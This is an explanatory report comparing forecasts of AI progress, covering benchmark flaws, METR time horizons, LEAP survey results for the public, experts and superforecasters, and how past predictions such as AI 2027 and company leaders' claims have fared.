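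Other benchmarks also have faults, and some of them make AI look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its systems often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests lower scores and the exposure raises them, so the scores could be too high or too low overall. Small differences between top systems on this benchmark mean very little.

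Scores can also depend on the software that manages a model's memory and tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Skeptics can reasonably insist on the lower score, but no system had scored above 1% when the test came out in March 2026. METR's tasks seem less sensitive to the software. When METR ran its original tasks with different software, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78.

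### From clean tests to messy work

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon. However, METR finds that on its tasks, 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as 50% horizons.

AI systems do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and involve no colleagues, and few of which penalize mistakes. METR found that AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic checks. In software, many of their code changes pass the tests but are not good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

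The clearest figures on the size of the gap come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often coding agents completed real tasks from the company's researchers on their own. The last two rows of the table below apply METR's formula to OpenAI's percentages, treating tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
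|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The calculation uses only two data points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, working from OpenAI's more detailed data, also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He estimates it at about 16 minutes, after allowing for researchers who gave the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, and at about nine minutes based on a similar chart from Google. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer.

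Part of that difference may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's testers are new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task it counts as 16 minutes might count as two hours or more on METR's scale. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

### What has stayed hard

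METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same method outside software, to areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with less robust data. Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Some of the weakest results are on tasks that call for judgment. In the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. One Useful Thing,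 which otherwise describes AI's progress as impressive, calls AI "quite a bad long-form writer".

A likely cause is the way companies train these systems. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a computer can check the result at once, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where the outcome may take years to become clear and experts may still disagree about it. Benchmarks also mostly need tasks that a computer can score, so the record of fast progress comes largely from the kinds of work on which AI improves fastest.

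## How do the public's predictions differ from those of experts and superforecasters?

The public usually predicts less AI progress than experts do, and the gap tends to widen for later dates. For the next year or two, the public's forecasts are often close to the experts' and occasionally higher. The best evidence on this comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey.

### Who makes the forecasts

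Murphy and colleagues looked for the experts a policymaker would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists who work on AI, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. They also asked each person they invited to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. The first three survey waves, which began in June 2025, included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

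Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists took part, and they were not typical of the rest. Of the participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as whether a researcher thinks forecasting AI is worth the time.

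The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts and 29 for the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. All three groups can also win prizes for accuracy.

The institute recruited its public sample on CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to take part in research. It invited about 2,600 people, most of whom had stayed in its earlier projects for several weeks. Murphy and colleagues later dropped 35 people who rushed through the surveys and wrote almost nothing to explain their answers.

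They also checked whether poor forecasting skill could explain the public's answers. They split 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their scores on 24 earlier questions about events within six months, such as Meta's share price on a given day. They then compared the two groups' forecasts about AI. The forecasts were indistinguishable in 50% of the comparisons, while the more accurate group predicted less progress in 28% and more in 22%. So the public's lower forecasts don't seem to come mainly from its weaker forecasters.

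A bigger worry is that people who enjoy spending half an hour on AI forecasts may like AI more than other Americans do. LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, provides some evidence of this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public sample expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years. In Pew's 2024 survey, about one in six US adults did. Experts' answers were almost the same in both surveys, at 57.5% in LEAP and 56% in Pew. Differences in wording and the passage of time may explain some of the gap between the two public samples, although Rutgers found that Americans' overall confidence in AI barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026. Attitudes toward AI aren't forecasts, but if LEAP's public sample is unusually friendly to AI, the gap between experts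 and ordinary Americans could be wider than LEAP shows.

### Sixty-eight forecasts

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from the first three waves. They used only questions where it is clear which answers indicate more AI progress. This excluded a question about the number of jobs in different kinds of work, a subject many people care about, because employment could rise or fall as AI improves.

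| Compared with the experts, the group predicted | Public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Less progress | 71% | 26% |
| More progress | 21% | 4% |
| No detectable difference | 9% | 69% |

The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test to decide whether two groups differed. The test ranks all the forecasts from both groups together and checks whether one group's forecasts are concentrated toward one end. The researchers counted a difference when, if the groups held the same views, chance would produce a ranking that lopsided less than 5% of the time. Because the test uses only the order of the forecasts, a few extreme answers can't decide the result.

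The test can detect a difference that is too small to matter, so the researchers also measured the size of the difference with Cliff's delta. If every expert is paired with every member of the public, Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It would be 0 if neither group tended to give higher forecasts and 1 if every expert's forecast were higher than every member of the public's.

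Across the 68 forecasts, the public tended to expect less progress than experts did, but their predictions overlapped a lot. Cliff's delta was 0.16 in the direction of experts expecting more progress. Leaving ties aside, this means that if you pair a random expert with a random member of the public, the expert expects more progress 58% of the time.

Group size also affects the tally. With more than a thousand members of the public, even a delta of 0.085 (about 54 pairs out of 100) on one of the forecasts about driverless rides counted as a difference. With only about 60 superforecasters, a delta of 0.14 on a drug forecast did not. So the 69% in the table partly reflects the small number of superforecasters. The average gap between experts and superforecasters was 0.098, more than half the average gap between experts and the public.

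The 68 forecasts are also not independent evidence, because they come from 14 questions, many of which asked for several dates and three percentiles for each date. Someone who doubts that AI will help discover drugs could give lower answers on nine of the 68 forecasts for that reason alone. The tests, unlike the medians, use unweighted answers, so they describe the participants and not the US population.

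One popular idea about experts found little support. People often assume that economists are skeptical of AI and that employees of AI companies are bullish. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of experts with one another in 408 ways and found a difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when luck alone would produce about 5%. The experts disagreed a great deal, but knowing someone's field told you little about what they would predict. (Each group was small, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences.)

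### Drugs in 2027 and drugs in 2040

A question about medicine most clearly shows the public expecting more in the short run and less in the long run. Panelists estimated how much of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs would come from drugs that AI had helped discover. A drug counted only if AI played a significant part in a process that would probably not have happened without post-2022 AI abilities. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025.

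The public's median forecast for 2027 was 2.5%, and the experts' was 1.6%. For 2030, the two groups' medians did not differ significantly. For 2040, the public's median was 15%, the experts' was 25%, and the superforecasters' was 45%. From 2027 to 2040, the median forecast rose sixfold among the public and roughly sixteenfold among experts.

The experts' lower forecast for 2027 probably reflects what they knew about drug approval. One of them wrote that approval typically takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered the last stage of trials. Anyone who knows this will forecast almost nothing for 2027, however promising AI seems, while others may assume that because AI is already good at many things, it must be finding drugs too. The delay matters much less by 2040, and forecasts for that year depend more on how good people think AI will become.

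The public expected more than the experts on four of the nine drug forecasts, less on three, and about the same on two. Those four are a sizable part of the 14 or so forecasts, 21% of the tally, on which the public expected more.

The public and the experts differed most about how large the change could be and least about how small it could be. For 2040, the typical expert saw a 25% chance that AI-discovered drugs would bring in more than 43% of the revenue, while the typical member of the public put that threshold at 23%. The gap between the two groups, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.12 for the low-end forecasts, 0.28 for the medians and 0.37 for the high-end forecasts. Forecasts of driverless rides in 2030 followed a similar pattern.

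Members of the public were also fairly sure of their own answers, considering how much they disagreed with one another. Across the questions where this could be measured, individuals' own uncertainty accounted for 37% of the total spread in the public's forecasts, compared with 49% for the experts, and disagreement between people accounted for the rest. When a group disagrees that much, many of its members have to be wrong, so wider ranges would have been safer. We can't tell whether the public's ranges were too narrow until more questions resolve.

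The experts also disagreed widely around their median. The middle half of their forecasts for 2040 ranged from 10% to 50%, so a member of the public who said 15% was within that range.

### Why the public gave "rapid progress" a higher chance

Panelists also read descriptions of three futures and judged how likely each was to match the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves difficult problems on its own. In the rapid one, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, one AI agent can write a novel fit for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the film contract, and AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. The average member of the public gave the rapid future 26%, and the average expert gave it 23%. (Panelists formally estimated how many of the panel's members would choose each description in 2030, and critics dispute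 whether the answers are really probabilities.)

The three-point gap is small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The gap is odd because the same people expected less than the experts on most of the questions that included numbers.

Uncertainty alone could push the public's forecasts above the experts' on one kind of question and below them on the other. People who are unsure may spread their answers evenly. With three futures to choose from, someone with no idea would give each about 33%, and the public's 26% is a little closer to that than the experts' 23%. A question about a quantity has no such even split, so the same person may stay near the present value shown on the screen, which makes for a low forecast.

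It doesn't fit the answers to another question, in which panelists divided 100% among six possible levels of impact for AI. An even split would give the top two levels 33%, but the public gave them 22% and the experts 32%.

Another explanation is that a vivid description makes a future seem more likely. That might also be why about half of the Americans in the Bryson Gillette poll, after reading a detailed description of expert-level AI, expected it within two years, while LEAP's public sample forecast far slower progress when asked about the length of a software task. The two surveys sampled different people, so this comparison is only suggestive. Anyone who quotes a single poll on what Americans expect from AI should check whether it asked respondents to judge a detailed description or a number.

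### AI's place among the great inventions

The question with six levels asked panelists for the probability that AI would reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. The levels come from a scale by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact on society, much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the VCR, and Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at Level 10.

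In the summer of 2025, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would reach Level 8 or higher, and the public gave 43%. The institute repeated the question in the spring of 2026. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

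Superforecasters' predictions changed the most. In 2025 they were about as close to the public's predictions as to the experts', but nine months later they were much closer to the experts'. Their distance from the public's predictions had doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 of a level. The most common view among superforecasters changed from AI being a technology of the decade to AI being a technology of the century.

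In an ordinary poll, a shift like this could mean only that different people had answered, but LEAP questioned the same people each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, notes in LEAP's favor that questioning a consistent panel repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so a change of 0.07 in the public's average could easily be noise.

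The public's forecasts hardly moved in those nine months, even though AI improved quickly. METR's 50% time horizon for the best systems went from a few hours to 16 or more, and in March 2026 a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who are surprised by fast progress would normally raise their forecasts. LEAP's public participants may not have followed AI news closely enough to be surprised, or they may have noticed the progress but not expected it to change society much, which is a doubt about diffusion more than about AI's abilities. We can't use this question to tell which group was right, because the institute considers it too subjective to resolve.

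An invention can transform society by doing damage, so a high level on this scale doesn't imply that AI is beneficial. In the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

Superforecasters now also predict faster progress than experts on at least one long-range question. In the eighth wave, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI does arrive, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.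 Neither date is a firm standard for judging the public because, according to the 2026 review, forecasters have historically tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and 2050 was 24 years away.

### When will AI complete an eight-hour task?

Two questions in the eighth wave were about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. Panelists forecast how long it would be by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours, so we can check whether each group's short-term and long-term expectations are consistent.

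The three groups nearly agreed in their predictions for the end of 2026, with medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts, and 3.5 for superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected the eight-hour mark in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2037.

The public's answers imply that the first doubling, from 1.5 hours to 3, would take a little over eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 is log₂(8 ÷ 3), or about 1.4 doublings, spread over the 10.5 years from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2037, so each of those doublings would take more than seven years.

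| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Year of 8-hour horizon | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 6.9 months | 1.3 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7.1 months | 2.8 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8.4 months | 7.4 years |

The public expected the horizon to grow by 1.5 hours in about eight months, but not to reach eight hours until 2037. If it kept doubling at the pace the public expected for 2026, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, almost a decade earlier. Even if it grew by only 1.5 hours every eight months, with no acceleration, it would get there in the spring of 2029. The usual explanation for this kind of error, that people find exponential growth unintuitive and extend trends in a straight line, therefore doesn't account for the public's date.

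The experts' forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. A straight line from their forecast for 2026 reaches eight hours in autumn 2028, but they predicted 2030. The superforecasters' date roughly matches a straight line. All three groups therefore expected growth to slow, and the public expected it to nearly stop.

Many members of the public must have expected progress to slow, or answered the two questions without connecting them. The medians, 3 hours for the end of 2026 and 2037 for reaching eight hours, come from separate questions, so perhaps nobody gave both answers. But if everyone had expected steady doubling and disagreed only about the speed, the people with the lowest forecasts for 2026 would also have given the latest dates for eight hours, and the same person would have been in the middle on both questions. Someone who expects steady doubling and eight hours in 2037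 would forecast only about 1 hour 40 minutes for the end of 2026, and the public's median was nearly twice that.

Some slowdown is reasonable to expect. In earlier waves, experts with low forecasts mentioned energy shortages and the possibility that AI is nearing the flat part of an S-shaped curve. The timing is harder to justify, because matching the public's medians would require a severe slowdown to begin within months, right after a year in which the horizon doubled.

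The form of the questions may be a better explanation. The review mentioned above lists framing and anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and both could apply to the public here. For the end of 2026, people had a recent figure and a short deadline, which kept all three groups close together. For the other question, they had to name a year, and the starting figure helped much less. Eight hours is also a full working day, so some people may have estimated when AI could do a person's job for a day instead. That is far harder than completing a well-defined software task, and 2037 is a much more sensible estimate for it.

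On May 8, 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, though other accounts put it nearer four hours. Both figures already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and the lower one was within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than half a year at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months.

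But METR might not have been able to measure it. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a system with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours, longer than any task METR had in May.

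## Whose predictions have come closest so far?

Few forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines, so any ranking of forecasters is provisional. People who expected fast progress have made the most accurate one-year forecasts of how AI would perform on tests of ability. AI experts underestimated progress, superforecasters underestimated it more, and the public's forecast for at least one mathematics benchmark in 2030 is already further off than the experts'. The boldest predictions by company leaders overestimated progress. Even enthusiasts underestimated revenue.

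### Scores from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and asked them 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

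Four of the results show how fast the participants expected AI to improve. Three are forecasts about the benchmarks MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is the year in which participants expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

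| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A score or a date can take many values, so these percentages are best read as the chance each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A well-calibrated group's percentages would spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50% over many questions. On four unrelated questions, such a group would average 24.6% or lower, as the experts did, about once in 25 tries, and 9.7% or lower, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand.

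The four questions are related, though, so the results could reflect one large surprise more than four separate ones. That makes it easier to attribute the experts' record to bad luck, but the superforecasters' record is harder to excuse, especially since they had underestimated progress before. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, but that by the second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters kept guessing too low.

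Some of the experts' lead over superforecasters on AI may come from enthusiasm for their own subject. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but this made them less accurate on climate technology. For the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median prediction was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

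Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and none that it beat the trend. These results give some support to people who distrust experts, but not to the view that AI will stay as it is. The no-change method did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks it must have done worse than both groups, since both expected at least some progress.

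The tournament's public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the 3rd percentile. Williams describes the sample as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered only some of the questions. The institute's summaries don't make clear whether those questions included the AI benchmarks, so the result can't count as a score for the public's views on AI.

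Many people seem to answer questions about the future without checking one answer against another. The graduates' median date for human extinction was the year 2500, and their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, about 62 billion people would be born by then. LEAP's public sample was similarly inconsistent about time horizons. Its forecasts for 2026 and for the eight-hour mark fit together only if progress nearly stopped.

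### Long-range forecasts that AI has already passed

Most LEAP forecasts are for 2030 or later, but some already look too low. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked experts and a sample of the US public to forecast AI's best score by 2030 on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. The median forecast was 75% among experts and 50% among the public. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%, so the public's forecast implies a gain of only about nine points in five years.

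In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's harder fourth tier. A system that solves nearly all of those problems should also do well on the easier Tiers 1 to 3. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, estimated on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index would correspond to about 85% on Tiers 1 to 3. Astra reached 167, which also suggests a high score on those tiers.

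So AI has very probably passed the experts' figure for 2030 about four years early, after first passing the public's lower figure. The 23% of experts whose medians were 90% or more seem to have come closest. However, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. Some of the gain since then may come from the corrections, since a system can match a wrong answer key only by making the same mistake.

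Coding forecasts went out of date even faster. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score on the hardest subset of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

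A reader of that post pointed out that the test was small. The subset had 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and the experts' 14% is about two. Before GPT-5.2, the best four systems had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Solving five is a clear improvement, but a gain of four problems is weak evidence about coding in general. The forecast is still wrong, because under the institute's rules the question can't now resolve below 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so some members of a usually cautious group may turn out to be the most accurate.

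LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The following month it released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). In early October the Navier–Stokes result was still OpenAI's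 claim. The Clay institute requires a solution to stand for two years after publication before it awards a prize.

If mathematicians accept the result, the question will resolve 14 years before its deadline. The Brier score would then be 0.16 for an expert who said 60%, 0.04 for one who said 81%, and 0.49 for one who said 30%. A single outcome would still be weak evidence of anyone's calibration.

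### A year ahead, the enthusiasts did well

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents were not a representative sample. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

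| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (Tiers 1 to 3) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. This pattern is consistent with good calibration, but five related benchmarks can't prove it. They also had an easier task than the XPT participants, who had to forecast up to three years ahead.

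The one overestimate may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI later found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified that affect at least 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A system can sometimes pass a faulty test, so 84% isn't a strict ceiling, but the faults suggest that the forecast score of 88% would be hard to reach through good programming alone.

The same people did worse at predicting OpenAI's official ratings of how dangerous its models are. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise during 2025, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Many of the forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts useful help with such weapons.

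These results do little to support the belief that human-level AI will arrive by 2030. Participants who expected it after 2030 predicted the 2025 results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks have little to do with replacing people at work.

### AI 2027, graded by its makers

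*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and then surpass people at everything during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the group. The story includes many numerical predictions with dates, so people can check it, though skeptics often treat it as the extreme case of hype.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number, it compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company at $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI got there in October, so the change took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

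Real-world progress averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but the group thinks this puts too much weight on computing power, the subject of seven of them. At the 65% pace, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

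AI 2027's predictions about capabilities varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' main model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published curve. That curve contained a mistake, so readers who relied on it expected considerably faster progress than the model implied.

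AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, so its judgment that most of the qualitative ones were "on pace" deserves less weight than the numbers. The group admits that some of those predictions were easy. Others were wrong, such as the prediction that the top company would lead by three to nine months, when the real lead was two months at most. But its staff also did well in AI Digest's open contest. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and that their worst misses came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

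### The time horizon at the end of 2026

Forecasters of every kind predicted the time horizon of the best system at the end of 2026, so their predictions can be compared unusually directly. LEAP's three groups gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the 80% horizon, and Claude Mythos Preview was already within that range in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from there, it will be about 12 hours at the end of the year. The central model behind AI 2027 implied three working weeks, or about 120 hours.

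On that projection, the experts would be too low by a factor of about 3.5, the public too low by a factor of four, and AI 2027 too high by a factor of ten. The 12-hour figure is an extrapolation, and METR may not have enough long tasks to confirm it. If the actual horizon is longer than about 20 hours, AI 2027 would be off by a smaller factor than the experts.

Even a well-informed forecaster can quickly fall behind AI progress, as Cotra did. She had finished third in the AI Digest contest. On January 14, 2026, she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

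She relied on more than METR's 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain. Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person over eight hours, and other AI agents had built a web browser and other large programs from precise instructions. Her new guess may still turn out too high. Doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours or more would give about 60 hours at the end of 2026, above her first range but below her second guess. Her other January forecast, 169 on the Epoch index, looks close to right, since Astra was two points short of it in September. She seems to have judged the general pace of AI well but underestimated how quickly it would improve at long software tasks.

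### What company leaders predicted

Skeptics who say that AI developers exaggerate have good examples. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and he was clearly wrong. By then the best system succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people about five hours, and the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 of the math benchmark FrontierMath was 41%. The systems that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad all failed its hardest problem, which some of the teenage contestants solved.

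In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) provides the most favorable evidence for his forecast, because few companies use AI as heavily for coding. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. So Amodei was wrong about the date even for his own company, and more so if he meant code everywhere. But the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a skeptic who expected little change there would have been much further off.

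The leaders' predictions of human-level AI can't yet be scored, because most of their deadlines haven't passed and many leaders haven't given a definition that an opponent would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would arrive "pretty soon", a prediction with no deadline. LEAP asked a more specific version of the question, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would have reported valuations of $10 billion or more.

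### Revenue, productivity and driverless cars

Forecasts of AI adoption have gone wrong in different ways from forecasts of AI ability. The enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that included an outdated figure for OpenAI, when the true value was probably about $6.4 billion. But many of the participants who explained their reasoning seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given about $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

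Cotra made the same mistake when she forecast $17 billion. She was too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of the usual complaint that AI does well on tests but disappoints in use. For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion for the three companies. In August, Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's annual rate above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies had nearly reached her figure four months early, without counting xAI.

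AI 2027 came close in projecting that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be $18 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was about $20 billion. One of the graders later wrote, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

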